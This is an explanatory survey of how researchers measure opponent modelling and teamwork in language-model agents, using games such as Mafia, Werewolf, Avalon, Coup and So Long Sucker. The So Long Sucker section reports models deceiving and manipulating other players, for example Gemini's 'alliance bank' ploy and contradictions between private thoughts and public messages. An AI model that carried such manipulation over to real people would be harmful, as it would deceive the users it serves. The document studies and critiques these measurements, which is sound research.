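# Measuring opponent modelling and teamwork in language-model agents with competitive and hidden-role games

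## Opponent modelling, teamwork and hidden-role games

Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon are party games known as hidden-role or social-deduction games. A small minority of the players secretly form a team and know one another. The other players know only their own roles and have to find that minority through discussion and voting before it wins. Since about 2023, researchers have had language models play these games to test whether they can work out what their opponents intend and coordinate with teammates. Researchers also use other games for this purpose, including poker, the negotiation game Diplomacy, and Codenames, in which one partner gives one-word clues and the other guesses which words on a board each clue points to.

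Opponent modelling and teamwork matter wherever language models have to deal with people or other models whose interests differ from their own. Both are hard to measure from match results. A player can win because it read its opponents well, because its partners did, because the opponents blundered, or because it drew the easier role.

### How a language model plays a game

A language model by itself only continues text. To have it play a game, researchers add a harness, the software that runs the game, writes the prompts, stores memory and turns the model's text into legal moves. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model plus the harness. Each turn, the agent receives a description of the situation as text and replies with actions or messages.

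*MINDGAMES* (2026), the report of a competition between language-model agents, describes a typical game loop. A simulator keeps the full state of the game, including secret roles. On each turn, it sends the player a text description of what that player may see, and the model replies in text. If the reply has the required form, the simulator treats it as a move, updates the state and goes on to the next player. If not, the player may get another try, the software may substitute a default move, or the match may end, depending on the game.

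The harness is part of what an experiment measures. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of Avalon, its role and private knowledge, a summary of earlier rounds and the transcript of the current discussion, then asked it for a move. The model had to write the summary itself, round by round, because it could not take in a whole game at once. A model that understood its opponents could therefore still lose because it had written a poor summary. A separate call to a model turned its answer, such as "I would like to choose players 1, 3, and 4", into something the game engine could read.

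### Inferring, predicting, replying, winning

Opponent modelling means inferring another player's goals, beliefs or strategy from evidence, and using the inference to predict or respond to its moves. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and knowledge to others and to reason with them. The two overlap, but each can occur without the other. A reader who follows a character's mistaken belief through a novel uses theory of mind without facing an opponent. A poker player who notices that an opponent folds to every large raise can exploit the habit without considering what the opponent believes. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses "opponent modelling" in roughly this sense for poker, to mean adapting to an opponent's tendencies and exploiting them. To give models a chance to do this, the study had each pair play 100 hands in a row with the full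 history in view, and showed both players' cards after every hand.

A win can mix together four things that an evaluator would want to measure separately: whether a player infers something about another player's state (she is a werewolf), predicts her next move (she will accuse the Seer, the player who can learn others' roles), chooses a good reply, and gets the payoff.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A player who knows that someone is a werewolf may still not know whether she will defend her partner or sacrifice him. A player may also predict correctly and reply badly, which van Duijn and colleagues illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. A person who discovers that an opponent always plays rock will predict rock and play paper. Language models, they say, can behave like a player who predicts rock and still plays scissors, which they call the knowing-doing gap.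 The connection between decision and result is the weakest, because a sound decision in poker can lose to an unlucky card, and the payoff in a team game also depends on the other players.

### A six-player game of Mafia

Suppose six people play Mafia. Ana and Ben are mafia, and each knows the other is. Clara is the doctor, Dev is the detective, and Emma and Finn are plain villagers. Each night, the mafia privately agree on a victim, the doctor can shield one player, and the detective can learn one player's side. Each day, the survivors talk openly and vote one player out. The village, which includes the doctor and the detective, wins when no mafia remain. The mafia win as soon as they make up half of the remaining players.

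On the first night nobody has spoken, so the players have almost no evidence about each other's roles. Ana and Ben most want to kill the detective but can only guess who that is, and they need to agree on one target. They choose Emma. Clara, also guessing, protects Finn, so Emma dies. Dev checks Ana and learns that she is mafia.

That leaves two mafia and three villagers. If the vote removes a villager, the sides will be equal and the mafia will win. Dev knows the fact that could prevent this, but announcing it would make him the obvious target for the next night. The others also cannot check his word, so he has to judge how Clara and Finn will react to a player who suddenly claims to be the detective. He speaks up, and Ana answers that *she* is the detective and Dev is lying. Clara and Finn now have to consider what Dev and Ana would each gain by lying.

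Deduction alone won't save them either. A majority of five is three, so Dev, Clara and Finn must all vote for the same person. If Finn has excellent reasons to suspect Ben and votes for Ben, a correct inference is wasted.

Ben, by contrast, knows which side each player is on but has to estimate what the others believe. If either Clara or Finn doubts Dev, Ben should stand by Ana, because two mafia votes plus one villager's would eliminate Dev and win the game at once. If both believe Dev, defending Ana only links Ben to her. He concludes that both believe Dev and votes against Ana, his own partner. The players eliminate her by four votes to one.

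On the second night Ben most wants to kill Dev. Clara, the doctor, expects this and protects Dev. Ben anticipates that the doctor will do so and kills Finn instead. Dev checks Ben that night and accuses him in the morning, and Ben accuses Dev in return. Clara has the deciding vote. She can infer from the rules that Ana was mafia, because the game would have ended with Ana's exile had she been innocent. To work out whether Dev or Ben was Ana's partner, she has to ask whether a mafia member would have exposed his own partner on a day when one stray vote would have won him the game. She thinks not, so she and Dev vote Ben out.

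The village wins. Emma is on the winning side without having spoken, and we can't tell from the result whether Finn voted against Ana only because she talked too much.

Werewolf is the same game under other names, with werewolves for the mafia and a Seer for the detective. The version most common in research has eight players: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) simulated this version with players who never speak and vote at random, and the Villagers won 1.2% of 100,000 games. Random votes seldom give anyone the majority that an exile requires, so the low win rate reflects the Villagers' lack of coordination as much as their lack of information.

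### From written stories to games

Before turning to games, researchers tested language models' theory of mind with short stories that psychologists already used to test children, since a story is easy to paste into a prompt. The classic example is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Someone puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child is asked where the first person will look. A child who keeps track of other people's beliefs will point to the old place. In a related test, a container holds something other than what it appears to hold, and the child has to say what a newcomer will expect to find inside.

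In early 2023 Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 handled false-belief stories about as well as a nine-year-old. Ullman (2023) altered these stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one original, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe it was full of chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave chocolate a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when the story said that Sam cannot read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave "basket" a probability of 99%.

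Not every answer flipped. Another question about the transparent bag, on what Sam loves eating, came out at 58% for popcorn, although a stray double space in the prompt was apparently enough to reverse it. Ullman argues against averaging over such cases. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, even though it scores 99%.

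Pi and colleagues (2025), whose work Keller and Eisenmann summarise, offer another explanation. They examined the errors and found that many came from a gap in ordinary knowledge. For example, the model had not worked out that Sam can see the popcorn through a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when they stated such facts explicitly. This explanation fits the bag story better than the one about Mark, who moved the cat himself, although Mark's story is less clear because it adds that neither man knows what happened while they were away.

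Later models did better. GPT-4 reached human level on established false-belief tests in 2024, but those tests had probably been in its training data. On a newly written set, it scored about ten percentage points below people. Van Duijn and colleagues judge that frontier models now match people across a range of tests, at least in the answers they give, but still attribute much of the early success to leaked test items and familiar formats. Ullman had expected this problem, because once someone publishes a systematic set of altered stories, the next model can train on it.

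One reason for testing models with games instead of stories is that games have no answer sheet to memorise, because the right move depends on what the opponents do. Another is that a story only requires the model to comment once, from outside, on a third person's belief. In a game, a player has to act on its own reading of the others and revise it as they talk, while they try to read the player in turn. The drawback is that the score can no longer be attributed to a single answer, or even to a single player.

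### From CICERO to Werewolf Arena

The best-known early player was a purpose-built one. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, promise one another whatever they like, and then all move at once. Meta's CICERO, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe, combined a language model trained on messages from some 40,000 human games with a separate planner. The planner held an explicit model of every opponent. It assumed that player *i* chooses a policy π (a set of probabilities over moves) that makes

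*u*(π) − λ · *D*(π, τ)

as large as possible. Here *u* is the value the player can expect from the policy, τ is what a human would probably do in that position after that conversation, *D* measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how much the departure costs. CICERO thus expected people to play partly for gain and partly out of habit, and then picked its own best reply.

In one example, CICERO, playing France, proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, CICERO's planner estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and pulled its own fleet back. When England replied with hostility, the planner estimated about a 90% chance of an attack and attacked first. Over 40 games in an online league, CICERO averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. However, it treated messages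 only as evidence about the current turn's moves and did not model how messages might affect relationships between players over the rest of the game.

AvalonBench (October 2023) tested general-purpose models with prompting alone. In Avalon, a leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on the team, and its members secretly pass or sabotage the mission. The good side wins if three of the five missions succeed, unless the evil Assassin then identifies Merlin, the one good player who knows who is evil. Light and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play an ordinary good player, with rule-based bots in all the other roles. It was more accurate than a rule-based bot in the same role at judging which side the other players were on (76.0% against 71.8%), but its side won less often (22.2% of games against 38.2%).

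The comparison is rough because the model played only 30 games and could use table talk that the bot ignored. Without discussion, the model's accuracy fell to 60.7%. Players also revealed secrets in their table talk. In one game between copies of GPT-3.5, the Assassin publicly recommended a teammate for being loyal to Evil, and was mistaken about that teammate's loyalty.

Werewolf Arena followed in July 2024 and set six models from the Gemini and GPT families against each other. Players bid from 0 to 4 for the right to speak, so the choice of when to talk became part of the evidence. In one debate, the Seer exposed a Werewolf, and both Werewolves immediately bid 4 to defend the accused while the rest of the village bid 0 or 2. In the final between Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, Gemini came out ahead, especially as Villagers. Bailis and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's long-winded speeches,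 which the other side sometimes found suspicious. Each pairing played ten games, which is too few to rank the models. And since one model filled all the Werewolf seats and the other all the Villager seats, a difference in style could give the Werewolves away whatever their strategy.

Later studies are much larger and use far stronger models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran about 31,500 games of Werewolf between leading models of February 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranked highest. GPT-3.5's limitations in 2023 are therefore now mostly of historical interest.

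### What an evaluator has to settle

The difficulties in these early studies can be summarised as eight questions. Could a player win the game without thinking about the other players? Who played whom, how often, and did every model get a fair share of the easy roles? What did the player believe at the time, and was that belief correct? When an opponent follows a rule known to the researchers, can the model predict its next move? Did the partners help one another, or did the team succeed because of one strong player? Would a simpler rule, such as distrusting whoever hesitates, have produced the same moves? How well would people have played in the same positions? When training improves a model at Werewolf, does the model also improve at anything else?

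## Choosing a game that requires the ability

A game tests opponent modelling only if ignoring the opponents puts a player at a disadvantage. A simple check is to write a short program that ignores them and see how often it wins. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) ran scripted players of this kind in a card game where players collect sets of four animals through auctions and face-down offers. An offer may consist entirely of worthless cards, so the game appears to test bluffing. Seven low-cost language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, played one another and three scripts. One script judged every card by how far it advanced its own sets, whatever the price, and ranked above five of the seven models. Another, which counted cards and estimated each opponent's remaining money, ranked above six. Only Gemini 3 Flash clearly beat all three scripts.

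The models had little room to reason, and some of them bid money they did not have, so stronger models might do much better. Still, a player can evidently reach a respectable rank in this game without any idea of what its opponents intend.

### What a game hides, and from whom

The most important choice is what the game hides and from whom. If it hides a move for a single round, players have to predict behaviour. If it hides a role for the whole game, they have to gather evidence about another player. If it hides something from a teammate, as Codenames does, it tests whether partners can work out how the board looks to each other.

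*MINDGAMES* picked its four games by their information structure and by whether players' interests are opposed, shared or mixed. Players have a reason to deceive each other when their interests are opposed, and to make themselves understood when their interests are shared. When interests are mixed, a player has to judge how long another player's cooperation will last.

Talk lets players deceive and coordinate, but it also rewards fluency, so it helps to run the same game with and without talk. A player who meets an opponent once can only guess what a typical opponent would do. To adapt to a particular opponent, the player needs several rounds and a harness that preserves the history. If players can check claims against a public record, they may succeed through arithmetic rather than the social reasoning the evaluator wanted to measure.

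| Game | What is hidden | Interests | Talk | Can players check claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | The opponent's move, until both have chosen | Opposed | None | There are none |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | The others' choices in the current round | Mixed | Public chat | Promises, once the round is scored |
| Codenames | Which words belong to whom, from the guessers | Shared within a team, opposed between teams | One word and a number | Each guess reveals a word's owner |
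| Avalon | Who is evil, from most of the good side; who Merlin is, from the evil side | Two opposed teams | Free | Partly, from votes and mission results |
| Among Us | Who the impostors are, and whatever happens out of sight | Two opposed teams | At meetings | Only if they saw the event |
| Blood on the Clocktower | Roles, and whether one's own information is true | Two opposed teams | Free, dead players included | Seldom, since honest players can be misinformed |
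| Coup | Every player's cards | Everyone for themselves | Optional | By a challenge, or by counting exposed cards |
| So Long Sucker | Only intentions | Mixed: allies help, but one player wins | Optional | Against the open board |

### Winning without modelling anyone

In the *MINDGAMES* version of Colonel Blotto, two players each divide 20 troops among three fields every round. The larger force takes a field, and a player who takes two fields wins the round. Good players predict their opponent's next split from earlier ones, but a player can also win without predicting anything. For example, always sending 10–10–0 beats an opponent who always sends the natural-looking 7–7–6. A player can also ignore the opponent and follow an equilibrium strategy, a random mixture of splits that does not lose on average against anyone, however well the opponent has studied it.

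The three-player prisoner's dilemma lasts five rounds. After a public chat, each player secretly chooses whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the others. In every pair, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Only the player with the highest total wins. The game should reward players who can tell whose promises will hold, but a player can also win with a fixed plan of cooperating for four rounds and defecting against everyone in the fifth. Against two players who start by cooperating and then treat each opponent as that opponent last treated them, this plan wins by 34 points to 27. Defecting from the start would lose to the same pair by 18 to 19, because they would go on cooperating with each other. One successful *MINDGAMES* team put a similar plan of early trust followed by defection into GPT-5's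 prompt, so the agent's wins partly reflect what the team knew about the game.

In Codenames, the clue-giver knows which of the 25 words on the board belong to the team and has to predict how a partner will interpret a clue. Often the most common association is enough. Two copies of one model also have the same associations, so neither has to model the other. In *MINDGAMES*, a team could also win because the other side gave an illegal clue. In one game, the clue "metal", for three words, led a guesser to "brass" and then to "plant". Both were correct, but we can't tell from the score whether the clue-giver had meant "plant".

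A program can calculate who is probably evil in Avalon from the votes and mission results. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which a probabilistic model infers the roles this way and a language model handles the conversation. The agent won 67% of its games in a controlled study with human players. An agent can therefore do well at Avalon without its language model inferring anyone's role. The evil side can also win by luck, because in a five-player game with three good players, an Assassin who picks a good player at random finds Merlin a third of the time.

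In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks around a ship while impostors try to kill them unseen. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a text version in which a player's evidence consists of what it has seen and done and what others have said. A crewmate who walks in on a killing can identify the killer without reasoning about anyone's intentions, and under the usual rules the crew can also win by finishing its tasks. The votes that are informative about opponent modelling are those of players who saw nothing and have to decide whose account to believe.

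Blood on the Clocktower gives every player a different role, and some players receive false information without knowing it. The Fortune Teller, for example, picks two players each night and learns whether either is the Demon, but one other player, the Red Herring, also registers as the Demon. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes an eight-player contest for language models in which each model must write down several arrangements of roles that could explain what it has heard. The models played markedly better once the prompts required this. That makes sense because much of the game is a logic puzzle, and a player can make good progress by ruling out impossible arrangements without considering why anyone said what they said.

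### Coup: counting cards or reading players

Coup separates arithmetic from opponent modelling unusually well. The deck has 15 cards, three each of five roles, and every player starts with two cards face down. On their turn, players may claim any role and use its power, whether or not they hold it. If someone challenges the claim, the claimant loses a card if it is false, and the challenger loses one if it is true. The last player with a card wins.

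Huynh (2026), in *CoupVisor*, a program that advises human players, uses a standard formula for the chance that a player holds a given role. If *c* copies could still be in a pool of 15 cards and the player has *k* cards, the chance is

1 − C(15 − *c*, *k*) / C(15, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* cards from *a*. At the start of the game, *c* is 3 and *k* is 2, which gives 1 − 66/105, or about 37%.

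GPT-5 gave the same 37% figure in a benchmark by Imran, in which six models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played 53 six-player games. In another game, an opponent with one card left claimed to be the Duke. GPT-5 ruled out the discarded cards and its own, which left four possibilities, three of them Dukes. It put the chance of a Duke at 75% and did not challenge the claim.

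The count is correct, but it does not depend on who the opponent is. Opponent modelling begins with asking how often this player makes a false claim. Huynh assumes that players claim a role about 85% of the time when they hold it and 15% when they do not. At those rates, a claim of Duke raises the probability of a Duke from 75% (odds of 3 to 1) to 94% (17 to 1). If the opponent claims Duke equally often with and without the card, the probability stays at 75%.

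Imran treats the share of challenges that succeed in Coup as a measure of how well a model counts cards or models its opponents, and concludes that GPT-5 excels at opponent modelling. But the measure can't distinguish the two skills, and it favours a player who challenges only when nearly certain. Across games with and without public discussion, the two GPT-5 models won most often, although Gemini 2.5 Flash beat GPT-5 mini in the games without discussion. With only 53 games, that result may well be luck. Imran thinks luck may matter more than skill once models play Coup competently. The models' training data probably also included writing about Coup strategy.

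Never challenging is a surprisingly good rule. A challenger who is wrong takes the whole penalty, while every surviving player benefits when a bluffer loses a card. In 500 games between simulated players, Huynh found that the advice on whether to challenge matched the better outcome in 57% of decisions, while never challenging matched it in 82%. Most claims in the simulation were true, so a player who believed everything was seldom punished. These results are weak evidence of how often such a player would win a real game, but an evaluator should check how often players bluff before taking an agent's reluctance to challenge as a sign that it understands its opponents.

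### What chance alone would win

Hidden-role games need a chance baseline for each side, because the sides rarely start out equally likely to win. One example is six-player Mafia that opens with a night kill, if we ignore the doctor and the detective and assume that the players exile someone uniformly at random each day.

1. On the first night, the mafia kill a villager. Two mafia and three villagers remain.
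2. On the first day, the exile hits a mafia member with probability 2/5. If it misses, two mafia face two villagers and the mafia win.
3. After a hit, the surviving mafia member kills another villager. One mafia member and two villagers remain.
4. On the second day, the exile hits with probability 1/3. If it misses, the sides are equal and the mafia win.

The town therefore wins with probability 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15, or about 13%, and the mafia with probability 87%. For other sizes, let *V*(*t*, *m*) be the town's chance when a day begins with *t* townspeople and *m* mafia. Then

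*V*(*t*, *m*) = *m*/(*t* + *m*) · *V*(*t* − 1, *m* − 1) + *t*/(*t* + *m*) · *V*(*t* − 2, *m*),

with *V* equal to 1 when no mafia remain and 0 when the mafia are at least as numerous as the town. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) gives a recursive formula for the mafia's chances in the game without detectives.

Random exile is hard to improve on in a game without special roles. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, point out that the mafia can behave exactly like ordinary citizens until they have a majority, so the town has no evidence to act on. *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (2010) notes that the town can agree on a random draw and outvote the mafia. A town that does better than 13% in this simplified game is therefore using information the mafia revealed.

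That argument assumes that the townspeople vote together. If they vote separately, deliberate mafia votes greatly change the odds. Suppose exile takes three of five votes, both mafia members vote for the same villager, and each villager votes for a random other player. The town exiles a mafia member only if all three villagers pick the same one, which has probability 2 × (1/4)³, or about 3%. The mafia exile their target if at least one of the other two villagers also votes for that player, which has probability 1 − (3/4)², or about 44%. If nobody gets three votes, the mafia still win that night.

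A detective helps the town a great deal if the other players believe him. When he finds a mafia member on the first night, survives and persuades the town, the first exile is certain to remove that member, and the town's chance of winning rises from 2/15 to at least 1/3.

A doctor's save can lower the town's chance of winning if exile is random and compulsory. Suppose she saves the first victim and nobody afterwards. Six players now vote, and the first exile removes a mafia member with probability 1/3. After the next kill four players remain, and the second exile removes the other mafia member with probability 1/4. A miss on either day loses the game, so the town wins with probability 1/12, about 8%, compared with 2/15, about 13%, without the save. The extra survivor makes each exile less likely to hit the mafia but doesn't give the town an extra day. If the town may skip a vote, it can get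 back to 2/15. To do better, it has to use what the doctor learns from the save. If she knows whom she protected, she can usually conclude that this player is not mafia and vouch for them.

### Why win rates need a role beside them

Two of the six players are mafia, so a player who draws roles in those proportions and plays at chance level wins about 38% of games. An equally skilled player who is mafia in half of their games wins 50%.

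*MINDGAMES* shows how an average win rate can hide weak play on one side. An early version of one team's agent, built on GPT-5 nano, won 52% of its Secret Mafia games overall but only 16% on the village side. On the mafia side, successive versions won between 88% and 96%. Chance in the simplified game would give the village 13% and the mafia 87%, so the mafia results are less impressive than they look. Later versions improved mainly on the village side, where the win rate rose to 60%. The comparison with chance is only approximate, because special roles and the quality of the opponents shift the baseline.

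Models with similar overall ratings can also have different strengths. On Clocktower Radio's leaderboard, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro are rated 1747 and 1743, each with a margin of about 100 points. Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as the good team and 74% as the evil team, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% and 58%. For finding a model that reasons well about deceptive opponents, the win rate as the good team is more relevant.

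### So Long Sucker and the length of a game

A game's length can matter as much as its rules. In So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists devised in 1950, four players take turns placing coloured chips on piles. A player who matches the colour of the chip below captures the pile. Anyone who runs out of chips must drop out unless they can persuade another player to donate one. Allies are useful, but every alliance has to end because only the last player left wins.

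A player can have some success in So Long Sucker through learned habits. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained simple agents by self-play. After about 2,000 games, the agents consistently beat random players, but they earned only around half the possible reward and still made occasional illegal moves.

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reported 162 games from January 2026 between four language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. Its main finding was that the leading model changed with game length. GPT-OSS won 67% of games with three chips per player, which lasted about 17 turns, and Gemini won 9%. With seven chips, games lasted about 54 turns, and GPT-OSS's share fell to 10% while Gemini's rose to 90%. The write-up attributes this to manipulation that takes time to work. For example, Gemini repeatedly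 offered to keep its allies' chips in an "alliance bank", then closed the bank.

The fuller results in Apart Research's *Deception Scales* show that its headline result mixes the effect of game length with the effect of talking, because players could talk only in the long games.

| Chips per player | Talk | Games | Gemini 3 Flash wins | GPT-OSS 120B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 43 | 9% | 67% |
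| 3 | Yes | 43 | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | No | 10 | 70% | 20% |
| 7 | Yes | 10 | 90% | 10% |

When players could talk, the two models did equally well in the short game, so neither had a lead to lose in the long one. In silent games, the ranking did reverse between the short and long versions, and the change is too large to dismiss easily as chance, even with only ten long games. But players can't propose an alliance bank without talking. Gemini may have planned better or kept better track of the board over 50 turns, in which case the result would be useful evidence about the effect of game length but would tell us little about deception.

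The measures of deception are also weak. The study counted phrases such as "as promised" and "look at the board" as signs of gaslighting, although an honest player might use either. It also counted 107 contradictions between models' private thoughts and public messages, but attributed nine of them to GPT-OSS, which never used the tool for recording private thoughts. In 16 of the 162 games, all four players were copies of Gemini. The alliance bank disappeared in these games and the players talked about taking turns, but because the players were identical, we can't tell whether Gemini had judged its opponents or merely responded to friendlier messages.

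The models did much worse against people. In a later edition of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, 605 people each finished a game against three models, and the people won 88.4% of the games. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7% of its games. Qwen3 32B did best of the four original models, winning 9.4%, and people attacked it least. That may reflect skill at avoiding attention, but a player who seems harmless can survive for a long time without understanding the other players.

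*SLS-Bench v1*, the ranking built on these games, calls its results "not rigorous" because the models did not all face the same opponents under the same conditions. The planned second version will have each model play the same three opponents, score silent and talking games separately, and require at least 20 games per setting. Even then, a model that wins 10 of 20 games could have a true win rate from about 27% to 73%.

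## Running matches and rating the players

Before comparing models, an evaluator has to decide which model plays in which seat, what order the players speak in, what happens after an illegal move, and how to turn the results into a ranking. Any of these choices can change which model ranks first.

### Setting up the matches

The harness should stay the same throughout a tournament, because changing the prompt partway through would make early and late games incomparable. In a hidden-role game, it also has to keep a model's private reasoning out of its public messages. In the competition that *MINDGAMES* describes, some mafia agents exposed their teammates by leaking this reasoning. Several teams solved the problem by having the model write its reasoning in a marked block that the harness held back. Without such a fix, a model can seem bad at lying when it has only failed to keep its reasoning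 out of its messages.

In self-play, copies of one model fill every seat. This can show how often a model's werewolves beat its villagers, but it can't rank models, since the same model wins and loses every game. Copies also share habits, though this doesn't always help them recognise one another. In *SocialGrid*, Shindo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had six models play a simplified version of Among Us. The crewmates' votes were for an impostor 28% of the time when the impostors were copies of the crewmates' model and 30% of the time when they were a different model.

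In cross-play, different models play in the same game. Foaster, a French start-up that released a Werewolf benchmark in 2025, followed Bailis and colleagues in giving one model all the werewolf seats and another all the villager seats. This makes two models easy to compare, but each player's teammates are copies of itself, so they may agree without having to coordinate. Their similarity can also reveal them to opponents. In one of Foaster's games, Grok 4's two werewolves defended each other so reliably that the Qwen3 villagers identified them as a pair.

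The alternative is to mix models within a team, as Secret Mafia did in the MindGames competition. A model can then lose because of its partners, so the evaluator needs enough games for differences between partners to average out. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) also used "parallel games", comparing two models that had played the same kind of game separately, each against the same opponents. This reveals a model that makes everyone do worse in a cooperative game, including itself, and so would look no worse than the other players in the same game.

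Models also need to swap roles, and their names and speaking order need to be shuffled. Fu measured the effect of speaking order in *Who's the Impostor?*, using a four-player word game. Three players receive the same secret word and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. They take turns describing their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Speaking in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points (95% interval 0.55 to 1.64), even though a late speaker has heard more clues. The effect is much smaller than the differences between models, whose win rates as impostor ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%, but it would still bias a close ranking if one model always spoke last.

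Finally, the evaluator needs a rule for replies that are not legal moves. The choice of rule shaped much of the MindGames ranking.

### Turning results into ratings

A raw win rate is misleading when some models have faced weaker opponents than others. Rating systems correct for this by estimating a skill number for every player from the whole set of results. The best known is Elo, which comes from chess. If player *i* has rating *w*ᵢ and player *j* has rating *w*ⱼ, Elo predicts that

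P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*w*ⱼ − *w*ᵢ)/400)).

When the two ratings are equal, the formula gives 50%. If *i* is 430 points ahead, the exponent is −430/400, or −1.075. Ten to that power is about 0.084, so the formula gives 1/1.084, or about 92%. It uses only the difference between ratings, so a rating of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to the other players' ratings.

After each game, the winner takes points from the loser. The new rating is the old one plus *K*(*S* − *P*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *P* is the predicted chance of winning, and *K* sets how fast ratings change. Shindo and colleagues used a *K* of 64, so a favourite with a 92% chance gains 5 points by winning and loses 59 by losing. Ratings are updated after every game, so they depend on the order of the games, and after a short tournament they may not yet fully reflect the results.

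The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve but fits all the games at once. It gives each player a strength *s* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

The evaluator finds the player strengths that make the observed results most probable, so the order of the games doesn't affect the ratings. A player 12 times as strong as another should win 12 games in 13, or about 92%. On the Elo scale, a factor of 12 is a gap of about 430 points.

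Elo and Bradley–Terry compare two players at a time. TrueSkill also handles teams and games with more than two players, so the MindGames organisers chose it. It describes each player's skill by a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which start at 25 and about 8.3. μ changes far more after a surprising result than after an expected one, and σ normally shrinks as the player completes more games. TrueSkill assumes that a team performs as well as the sum of its members. This assumption fits hidden-role games poorly, because one villager who exposes the Seer can lose the game for the rest of the team.

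The σ matters as much as the rating. In the small-model division of Secret Mafia, the winner finished at 27.2 ± 2.8 and the runner-up at 23.8 ± 2.8. If the two errors are independent, there is only about an 80% chance that the winner was the stronger player.

For a plain win rate, the usual measure of uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With a share of wins *p* in *n* games, it is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

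where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 9 wins in 10 games, the middle of the interval is 0.79 and the margin is 0.19, so the true win rate could lie anywhere from about 60% to 98%. In Elo terms, the winner could be 70 points better than its opponent or 700. To get the margin down to five points for two evenly matched players takes nearly 400 games.

Ratings need uncertainty intervals too. Shoresh and colleagues drew 200 random subsamples of their games and recalculated the ratings from each. This shows how much a rating depends on which games were sampled. One MindGames team ran the results of its 434 test games through TrueSkill in 100 orders to average out the effect of order.

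### The MindGames competition

MindGames ran in 2025 as part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. One track covered Secret Mafia and the other covered the remaining three games. Each track had a division for open-weight models of under 9 billion parameters and one without limits.

| Game | Games played | After an illegal move | Final-stage games with an error |
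|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 9,319 | A second one in a row loses the match | 8.5% |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 7,556 | The software cooperates on the player's behalf | None recorded |
| Codenames | 6,482 | An illegal clue loses at once | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6,214 | Two bad votes in a row remove the player; the software silently corrects bad Doctor and Detective choices | 50.3% |

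From July to October, teams could enter and revise agents on an open ladder. The organisers kept some baseline agents online so that entrants always had an opponent, but this let entrants inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak ones. For the final stage, in October and November, the organisers froze the entries, reset the ratings and required at least 50 games of Secret Mafia or 30 of each of the other games.

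Errors were still a serious problem in the final stage. In Secret Mafia, 444 of 882 games contained at least one. Most were invalid moves, and some were attempts by the Doctor to protect a player who was already dead. The top agent in the small-model division erred in 4 of its 130 games, and its opponents erred in 129. In 61 of its games, an opponent made an error serious enough to cause a forfeit.

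An opponent's formatting mistake can decide the game. After the first night, two mafia usually face three villagers. If one villager then sends two unreadable votes in a row, the software removes that villager, the sides are equal, and the mafia win without persuading anyone. Games that broke down this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. *MINDGAMES* calls this an error-survival confound, meaning an agent can climb the ranking by staying in the game while others drop out.

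The winner took 73.1% of its games, or about 95, and at least 34 of those wins came without an opponent's forfeit. But only seven agents appear in that division's final ranking, so they kept meeting the same error-prone opponents, one of which erred in 111 of its 132 games.

*MINDGAMES* proposes a warning rule for other tournaments. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the typical failure comes less than halfway through a game's expected length, the ranking mainly reflects who survives other players' errors. Secret Mafia clearly meets both conditions. Codenames exceeds the error threshold, and the competition's organisers think its ranking reflects a mixture of skill and rule-following.

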